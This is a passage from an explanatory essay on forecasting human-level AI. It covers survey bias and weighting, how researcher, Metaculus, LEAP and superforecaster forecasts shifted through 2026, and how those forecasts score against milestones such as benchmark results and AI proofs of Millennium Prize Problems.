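Because of these selection effects, AI Impacts expects people further from AGI to predict more accurately, and it puts the difference between groups at a few decades at most. That is a reasonable guess, but an unrepresentative group can still be right. The 2047 date that ESPAI reported in 2023 fell within the 2030–2050 range that Klein's friends had given 16 years earlier. Opinion surveys cannot separate AGI researchers' enthusiasm from their knowledge, because both would make their dates earlier.

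### What weighting can and cannot repair

Polling companies such as YouGov also rely on volunteers, who sign up to a panel and answer surveys on many subjects. This removes one source of bias, because people do not join in order to talk about AI. The companies then weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age and education.

Return to the invented poll in which 50% of volunteers said "before 2050" and the true share was 35%. Suppose that graduates were far more likely to take part:

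| | Share of adults | Share of volunteers | Volunteers saying "before 2050" | All adults saying "before 2050" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 40% | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| Others | 60% | 20% | 34% | 29% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 50% | 35% |

To weight by education, the pollster counts each graduate as half a person and everyone else as three people. The result falls from 50% to 42% (0.4 × 54 + 0.6 × 34), which removes 8 of the 15 points of error. The other 7 remain because, in both groups, volunteers expected AI sooner than non-volunteers did. Weighting by education cannot fix that, because the non-volunteers' opinions are not in the data. Weighting also increases random error, so the 888 answers here would be only about as precise as 444 equally weighted ones.

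Weighting works well when the characteristics it uses explain most of the link between people's opinions and whether they answer the poll. For polls about AI, the most useful characteristic is probably interest in AI or use of it. Pollsters can weight by it only if they asked the volunteers about it and know how common it is in the population, which takes a good random sample.

Correcting one imbalance in a sample can also move a poll's forecast further from the experts' forecast. Most of *The Conversation*'s readers had degrees, and in several American polls people with more education or technical training were more doubtful about AI. Weighting Walsh's non-experts by education would therefore probably make their date earlier than 2039.

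Klein's poll can't be corrected for self-selection, because nobody knows who the 888 respondents were. More recent volunteer surveys, such as the AI 2025 forecasting survey, can at least include questions about the entrants. Repeated surveys like LEAP are subject to another kind of selection, because members of the public can drop out between waves, and those who stay may be the ones most interested in AI.

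## How opinion moved as AI improved

People have long suspected, and joked, that human-level AI is always a couple of decades away. If they're right, predictors aren't responding to AI but picking a comfortable number of years ahead, so the predicted date moves a year later every year. Before comparing opinion with progress in AI, it helps to know whether anything besides the passage of time changes the predicted dates.

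### Always twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. It used 95 dated predictions from the Singularity Institute's collection, dating back to the 1950s. Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence that experts prefer that distance, perhaps because it is near enough to make a researcher's work sound relevant but too far off for the prediction to be proved wrong during the researcher's career. They also tested the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

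Two other findings gave more reason to doubt the experts. Thirteen of the 33 non-expert predictions fell in the same 16-to-25-year range, so expertise seemed to add nothing. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed were spread out much like the others, which suggested that newer predictions would fail in the same way.

The first of these findings came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person reached their prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. An AI researcher who argued from a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, counted as both. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, acknowledged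 the error and credited the open data for its discovery. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictors' actual fields:

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but they now differ. The joke fits AGI researchers and futurists fairly well, but it fits ordinary AI researchers much less.

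AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found a flaw in Armstrong and Sotala's argument about failed predictions. Suppose that in 1982, 1992 and 2002 equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2012, all three groups' 10-year predictions have failed, but only two groups' 20-year predictions and one group's 30-year predictions have. Half of the failures are then 10-year predictions and only a sixth are 30-year predictions. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines than the full set even if people's habits never change. If the two sets look the same, recent predictors have probably behaved differently from earlier ones, whereas Armstrong and Sotala inferred that they had behaved similarly.

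AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI about equally far ahead, and the correlation between the year of a prediction and the wait it implied was only 0.13. Most of the predictions were made within two decades of one another, however, so forecasting habits had little time to change. The six public statements from before 1980 all implied waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. But the median respondent in Michie's 1972 poll said 50 years, so the people who made those statements were probably more outspoken than their colleagues and not typical of them.

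Public statements still predict earlier dates than surveys do. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same collection, the gap between statements and surveys of similar people is around a decade. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that people's greater readiness to publish early dates causes an error of less than a decade.

Predictors could keep saying that human-level AI is the same number of years away without ignoring the evidence. Suppose someone thinks that human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it is still absent after t years is 0.966^t, which falls to about one half at t = 20, so their median forecast is twenty years. If ten years pass without human-level AI and without any reason to revise the 3.4%, they can reasonably say "twenty years" again.

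### Researchers between 2016 and 2024

In the 2016 ESPAI survey, researchers' 50% date for HLMI was 45 years away, in 2061. If researchers always gave the same distance, they would have said 2067 in 2022. They said 2060, almost the same date as in 2016, even though GPT-3, a language model far more fluent than anything available in 2016, had come out in between. Their 10% date moved four years later.

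Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the date by which AI researchers expected a 50% chance of success moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for the full automation of labour. In that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022, and GPT-4, the following March. 80,000 Hours concludes that the researchers were as surprised as everyone else. Many of them knew the technology well, but they did not foresee the advance early enough to move their dates beforehand.

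The shift may be due as much to a public demonstration as to the underlying progress, since language models had been improving throughout the six years when the forecast date barely changed. Two intervals between surveys are too few to separate these explanations. The small panel surveyed in both 2016 and 2019 gave a date 14 years later the second time.

One answer from the fourth ESPAI survey, in December 2024, suggests that AI progress was more surprising in some subjects than in others. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. AI systems did so less than two years after the survey.

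### Metaculus since 2020

Metaculus users can revise their forecasts whenever they like, so the site records opinion between surveys. To count as AGI in its main question on the subject, one system must pass four tests, including a robotic one.

| Time of forecast | Median date for the first general AI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 |
| December 2023 | August 2032 |
| Early 2025 | 2031 |
| February 2026 | 2033 |
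| Mid-2026 | November 2030 |

The figures for 2020, 2025 and February 2026 come from 80,000 Hours, which reports that the forecast put human-level AI 50 years away in 2020 and had risen by two years in the twelve months to February 2026. Nearly all of the fall happened in less than four years. Since the end of 2023, the forecast date has moved later and then earlier again within a range of about three years, while AI has improved greatly. The mid-2026 forecast on Metaculus gave a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036.

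The forecast for a "weakly general" system, which needs no robot, followed a similar path. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a date about 25 years earlier than the one forecast in early 2020. The date later slipped to June 2028, then moved up to September 2027 in mid-2026. Judging by these later dates, forecasters who said in 2023 that weak AGI was three years away were somewhat too early.

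Other forecasters moved at around the same time. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team that follows AI closely and has an excellent record, gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, a considerably earlier forecast than its 2022 one. The superforecasters in the XPT answered in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the median date by which they gave a 25% chance of AGI was 2048. 80,000 Hours found that every group it compared had moved its estimates earlier in recent years. It also warns that Metaculus seems to attract people unusually interested in AI, so the crowd that gave 2070 may differ from the crowd that gave 2030.

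### The same people nine months apart

LEAP avoids that problem by surveying the same panel again. In summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies from 1 to 10. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (of the century), agriculture at 9 (of the millennium), and the rise of humans at 10. Each member divided 100% probability among the levels. The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026.

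| Group | Mean expected level, summer 2025 | Mean expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A change of 0.20 results if everyone moves 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. The equivalent shift would be 39 points for the superforecasters and 7 for the public. Superforecasters began well below the experts and closed about half the gap. The gap between the public and the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

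Most participants changed their forecasts little, though the averages don't show this. About 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The shift is clearer in the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, and superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

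These answers are about AI's impact, so they can't be converted into dates for human-level AI. Someone who already expected AI to be as important as electricity by 2040 could move their date a decade earlier without changing their answer. The second round also took place before the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

### A surprised public

Polls of the general public suggest more surprise than the LEAP figures do. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University telephoned a random sample of 1,397 American adults for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and asked whether AI was developing faster than they had expected. Of those polled, 51% said it was faster, 38% said it was about what they had expected, and 8% said it was slower. Women (56%) were more likely than men (45%) to say "faster", and Democrats (58%) were more likely than Republicans (51%). The share was similar among people with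 a four-year degree (53%) and those without one (50%).

The question relies on people's memory of what they used to expect, and many probably had no particular expectation. "Faster than I expected" may also express unease, since 80% of the same sample were concerned about AI. But people can be surprised by AI's progress without changing their view of 2040 if they assume that the recent burst was exceptional.

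By October 2026, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) had found that 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff at Anthropic, the AI company that ran the survey. Among American workers, 5% expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030, compared with over half of Anthropic staff.

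### What consistent beliefs look like

When forecasters keep moving their dates earlier, it is tempting to conclude that they will do so again. Probability theory offers a test of whether they should have moved further already. People with consistent beliefs can expect to change their minds, but they can't expect to change them in a particular direction. If they could, they would already have a reason to move. For any fixed event, such as human-level AI arriving by 2030:

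probability today = average of the probabilities they might hold next year, weighted by how likely each is

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2030. She thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will advance unusually fast over the next year, which would raise her estimate to 70%. Otherwise it would fall to 30%. Her beliefs are consistent because the weighted average of these two estimates equals her current one (0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30 = 40). She will probably revise downwards, but an upward revision would be three times as large. If she said 30% today and held the same views about next year, she would expect her forecast to rise by ten points on average, so she should raise it now.

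The test applies to the chance of an event by a fixed year, not to median dates. Someone who always gives human-level AI a 3.4% chance of arriving in the next year is consistent, although their median date moves a year later every year. Their chance of AI within four years is 12.9%. If a year passes without AI, their chance for the same deadline falls to 9.9%. The small possibility that AI arrives in that year, which would raise the chance to 100%, balances this fall (0.034 × 100 + 0.966 × 9.9 ≈ 12.9). So in years when human-level AI doesn't arrive, a consistent forecaster's median date should usually move a little later, and dates that keep moving earlier go against that tendency.

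Consistency also limits how often a forecaster should make a large move. Someone who starts at 10% can reach 50% at most one time in five. If they reached it more often, the average of their future forecasts would be above 10%. Suppose the Metaculus crowd of 2020 gave a 10% chance of general AI by August 2032, which is plausible for a group whose median date was about 2070. By December 2023 the crowd gave 50%, a jump that a consistent crowd would make at most one time in five.

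A long run of upward revisions suggests that people react too weakly to evidence. They may treat each advance as a one-off and go on expecting the old pace. Todd says he made this mistake in his early 2025 forecasts. He did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast and slow trends, but AI stayed on the fast one. Forecasters who notice this habit in themselves should revise their forecasts by more than the latest news alone seems to justify.

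There is much less evidence that experts as a group have this habit. ESPAI has published three dates for HLMI, which give only two revisions, one close to zero and one large. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers also became less confident that HLMI would arrive by 2027, even as they became more confident that it would arrive by 2047. In 2016 they gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and so more than 10% by 2027, but in 2023 they gave 10% by 2027.

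Revisions by different groups are not independent either. If five groups were each as likely to move later as earlier, and moved independently, all five would move earlier about 3% of the time. If they all moved in the same direction in response to ChatGPT, it would happen about half the time. The shifts to earlier dates in the ESPAI, Metaculus and Samotsvety forecasts between 2022 and 2023 are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

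The average forecast can drift when the sample changes, even if nobody changes their mind. If 100 forecasters give a 20% chance and 100 newcomers give 40%, the average rises from 20% to 30%, though all 200 may be perfectly consistent. This could explain part of the fall in Metaculus's forecast, because its membership isn't fixed. LEAP's panel avoids this problem, and the expected level on its scale should follow the same rule as a probability, but it has produced only one revision so far.

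### November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts every few months. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The term means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. New models had done better than expected on METR's measure of task length. Kokotajlo had also reduced the task length he thought such a system would need, from three years of human work to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

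The next revision was much larger. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. With this technology, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. In November the group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

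Lifland and colleagues' main reason was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They took this to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, so the forecast rests heavily on one rough estimate for one company.

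All three of the group's 2026 updates moved in the same direction. That would happen a quarter of the time if both directions were equally likely, so this alone is weak evidence of under-reaction. The 4% figure is stronger evidence, because the group's own model had given what happened a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

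Others shortened their forecasts in the same month. The forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his view, so his evidence was at least partly different from the AI Futures Project's.

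Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gave a later date in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published on 27 November. His median date for full automation was 2040. He put the chance at about 20% that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* had described him as a proponent of multi-decade timelines. Since 2040 was only 14 years away, he too may have moved his forecast earlier, unless the two descriptions refer to different milestones.

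In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly and that AI might automate AI research. They disagree with the early forecasters about the pace of AI's effects, which they argue will depend on how fast people and organisations change, and these change more slowly than the technology. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, progress in mathematics, where a proof can be checked, is weaker evidence about most other work than Patel takes it to be.

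## Scoring predictions against what happened

A revised forecast may be more or less accurate than the original, and only the outcome can show which. Human-level AI hasn't arrived, but the same groups also forecast smaller events, such as AI writing a school essay or winning a mathematics medal, and many of these have now happened or passed their predicted dates.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, a standard measure of a probability forecast, is the squared gap between the probability p and the outcome o, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

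Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If someone believes that rain has a 70% chance and reports a probability of q, their expected score is 0.7 × (q − 1)² + 0.3 × q², which simplifies to (q − 0.7)² + 0.21. This is lowest, and therefore best, when q is 0.7, their honest belief.

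Dates are harder to score, because a 50% date of 2047 isn't right or wrong in any single year. But a forecaster's curve gives a probability for every year, so anyone can score it year by year. Suppose that in 2016 one person gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2026 and another gave it 50% by 2061, and both thought the chance of arrival was the same in each year until it came:

| Check | 50% by 2026 | 50% by 2061 |
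|---|---|---|
| 2026, not yet arrived | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 2031, still not arrived | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 2031, arrived the year before | 0.13 | 0.63 |

Until human-level AI arrives, later forecasts always score better, and a forecast of "never" has a perfect score. A fair comparison would add up the scores for all the years before and after arrival, so it isn't possible yet. The 2016 ESPAI panel gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, which scored 0.01 when that year ended (lower is better). GovAI's public sample gave its own, easier version a 50% chance by 2026 and is about to score 0.25. The researchers have the better score so far, but arrival within a few years would reverse that.

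### Ten ESPAI milestones

ESPAI respondents forecast when AI would reach the same 32 milestones in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the team added seven harder or newer tasks in 2023. In June 2023 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the first two sets of forecasts with what AI had done by then. The table uses the median dates he gives for the 2016 and 2022 surveys. For the 2023 survey, it gives the year when the pooled forecast by Grace and colleagues reaches 50%. "By 2033" means within ten years of the survey.

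| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | By 2033 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | By 2033 | 2021 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | By 2033 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | By 2033 | 2022 |
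| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2023 | 2025 | By 2033 | 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a clothing-shop worker | 2021–22 | 2027 | By 2033 | Not by June 2023 |
| Beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | By 2033 | Not by June 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | By 2033 | 2026 at the latest |
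| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | Partly, by 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | September 2026 |

The dates down to Angry Birds come from Alexander, who warns that deciding when AI first achieved something is subjective. The Putnam date is an upper limit, because the Putnam is a contest for university students with known solutions, and by autumn 2026 AI was solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. The theorem milestone is harder to grade because meeting it requires AI to choose the theorems as well as prove them, routinely and without help.

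For the last row, respondents imagined giving AI a list of famous open problems, such as the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and having it solve one "without more input from humans". On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the standard equations for flowing fluids can break down. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* (2026), a group of AI agents produced the proof, and OpenAI checked it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

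A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial late suggestion (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*). The Riemann proof is more famous, but the Navier–Stokes result fits the ESPAI wording better because people seem to have contributed less to it.

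In 2023, researchers gave this milestone a 50% chance of being reached by 2050, but it took less than three years. If they thought it had the same chance of happening each year until it did, their forecast implies a chance of about 7% by September 2026, which gives a Brier score of 0.86.

### Why 2016 looked better than 2022

Alexander was impressed by the 2016 panel's predictions. He counted six milestones that came earlier than predicted and six that came later or were overdue, so the panel was not biased toward early or late dates. His table seems to list seven or eight late ones, though, depending on rounding. The panel's only clear failure was Angry Birds, which respondents had been 90% sure AI would master by then. They correctly predicted that AI would write good school essays in 2023.

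The 2022 panel did much worse on the same questions. By June 2023 AI had reached nine of the 32 milestones, all before the predicted date. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. AI had reached three of them before the survey even began. The poker program Pluribus, for example, beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet respondents expected a machine that good in 2027. ChatGPT achieved five more about three months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. The order in which respondents expected AI to reach the milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

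The researchers may have found the questions about past achievements confusing and assumed they had misread them. That can't explain their answers about the five milestones that ChatGPT later reached.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a wait that sounded reasonable rather than working out a date. His figures support this, with 15 of the 32 median dates falling exactly ten years ahead in 2016 and 16 falling exactly five years ahead in 2022. Over those six years, the typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same wait. People who answer "five to ten years" for anything moderately hard will seem accurate only if the milestone happens to be that far off, and not if it is three months away.

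The panels' results differ partly because of when Alexander graded them. No median date from 2022 was earlier than 2024, so in June 2023 none of those forecasts could yet have been too early. A fairer test is to count the milestones AI reached before the date by which the panel gave them a 10% chance of being reached. If the forecasts were well judged, AI should have reached about three of the 32 that early, but it reached eight. That is still a bad result, though less bad than it looks, since one system accounted for five of the eight.

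The 2016 panel's accuracy also depends on how one averages its forecasts. Grace and colleagues pooled respondents' curves and got 2026 for the school essay, which was three years late, and 2024 for simple Python code, which was closer than Alexander's median of 2026. Alexander also wrote before AI's advances in mathematics. The 2016 respondents had put the Putnam contest 35 years away and publishable theorems 50 years away. By late 2026, their mathematics forecasts had proved off by decades, while several other tasks, including folding laundry, had taken longer than they expected.

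### Superforecasters and experts in the XPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected its forecasts in 2022, before ChatGPT, and four of its questions about AI now have answers. MATH is a test made of competition problems, MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The fourth question concerned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

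| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Either group would have scored better by forecasting 50% every time.

Experts predicted AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did. But across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered energy, weapons and climate, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon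 dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

Four questions are a small sample, and the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them, so the misses are closer to one large surprise than to four separate errors. Other evidence suggests that AI is unusually hard to forecast. Alexander cites Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, in which users' forecasts beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 1.25 points overall, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. The AI questions may just have been harder.

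### A Millennium Prize Problem by 2040

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported that its experts gave a median 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. They answered in August and September 2025, about a year before the Navier–Stokes proof and 14 months before the Riemann proof.

The experts' median probabilities were 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. According to LEAP, superforecasters and the public gave much the same probabilities. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less.

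Many with high forecasts cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was within about a year and a half of solving one of the Millennium problems, which reporters later identified as Navier–Stokes. His timing was nearly right, but it was a rival company that succeeded, about 20 months after his statement. Doubters dismissed such statements as corporate talk. They pointed out that a gifted teenager can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon using known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a mathematician's whole career. Several thought that success would need an entirely new kind of AI system, and one expert wrote that current models could not do this kind of creative mathematics at all.

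These forecasts can't be formally scored yet, because the LEAP question depends on a decision by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the Clay institute requires a solution to be published, at least two more years to pass, and mathematicians to generally accept it. Recognising the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, took seven years. If AI only assisted, five specialists must also judge that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

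Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the panel's medians.

| Deadline | Median expert | Mayland | Expert's score | Mayland's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, no prize possible in time | 10% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| 2030, if the institute accepts a proof by then | 20% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2040, if the institute accepts a proof by then | 60% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 |

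Under this rule, the experts will get an excellent score for 2027 even though AI solved two of the problems before that year began. The rule may also explain part of the low figure for 2030, as Mayland acknowledges. It explains little about the 2040 figure, because AI managed the task in one year and the median expert had given a 40% chance that it would still not have done so after 15 years.

Metaculus users were similarly late. As of mid-2026, 17 users gave a median date of December 2035 in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), and a 26.5% chance before 2030. The question required an AI working independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, so it also includes a delay for publication.

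### Coding scores and longer tasks

LEAP's coding forecast went out of date faster than any other. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the median forecast for 2030. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected faster progress, with a score of at least 60% by 2030.

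That 33% was 5 problems out of 15. One reader noted that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to those AI had already solved. With 15 problems, chance can easily move a score by 12 points. The result still counts against the forecasters, who knew how small the steps on this test were, but it is weaker evidence of a leap in ability than it looks in percentages.

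METR's measure of the longest software task that AI can complete is a steadier guide. In spring 2026, the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.5 hours from superforecasters, 3.4 from experts and 3 from the public. METR's result of 8 May, 3 hours and 6 minutes, was already above the public's forecast.

The groups differed much more about eight-hour tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach that length in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. By December 2026 the leading models often completed day-long jobs. Their success rate may have been below the 80% that METR requires, but their performance makes 2037 look far too late and the other two dates doubtful.

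### Forecasters who were about right

Not everyone underestimated AI. In the AI 2025 forecasting survey, 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning engineering (1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
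| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Ordinary computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were within 13 points, and only the one for Cybench was far too low. Forecasters overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified. Some had reasoned that scores usually rise quickly towards the maximum once they start climbing, but this one fell short of it.

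OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model during the survey helped the forecasters. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and that the announcement came partway through. The model scored 24% on FrontierMath, already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. About two-thirds of the ranked forecasters answered after the announcement. Without it, the FrontierMath forecast would also have been too low.

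These forecasters also looked only a year ahead and had recent scores to extrapolate from, whereas the XPT's participants looked three years ahead. They were an unusual group, too, since most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their success shows that people who follow AI closely can predict test scores a year out, but not that AI researchers or the public could have done so.

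The same group did less well away from benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual rate of revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from its models in several areas. The ratings for cyberattacks and for AI acting autonomously both rose, as they had thought more likely than not (60% and 65%). They gave only 30% to a rise for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the organisers counted that as having happened as well. The average Brier score for the three is 0.26, no better than tossing a coin. (In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the weapons question unresolved, because OpenAI had changed its rating system.)

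### From beaten benchmarks to human-level AI

The forecasters' benchmark predictions were about right, and their median date for HLMI was 2030. The AI Futures Project observes that this would "naively" put the world on track for HLMI in 2030. But respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later predicted the benchmarks about equally well, so the results don't favour either group's date. In the XPT, likewise, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with participants' views of long-term risks.

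Forecasters who expect similar benchmark scores next year can still differ by decades on when human-level AI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median forecast was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who argued that it was several decades away. A model could beat experts on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, and still be unable to run real AI research. The benchmark's tasks are well defined and give quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once.

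How much an early result should move a date depends on how much likelier that result is if human-level AI is near. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance that it will arrive by 2035. They think that benchmarks would fall early in 80% of the cases where it does and in 40% of the cases where it doesn't. When benchmarks do fall early, the chance rises to:

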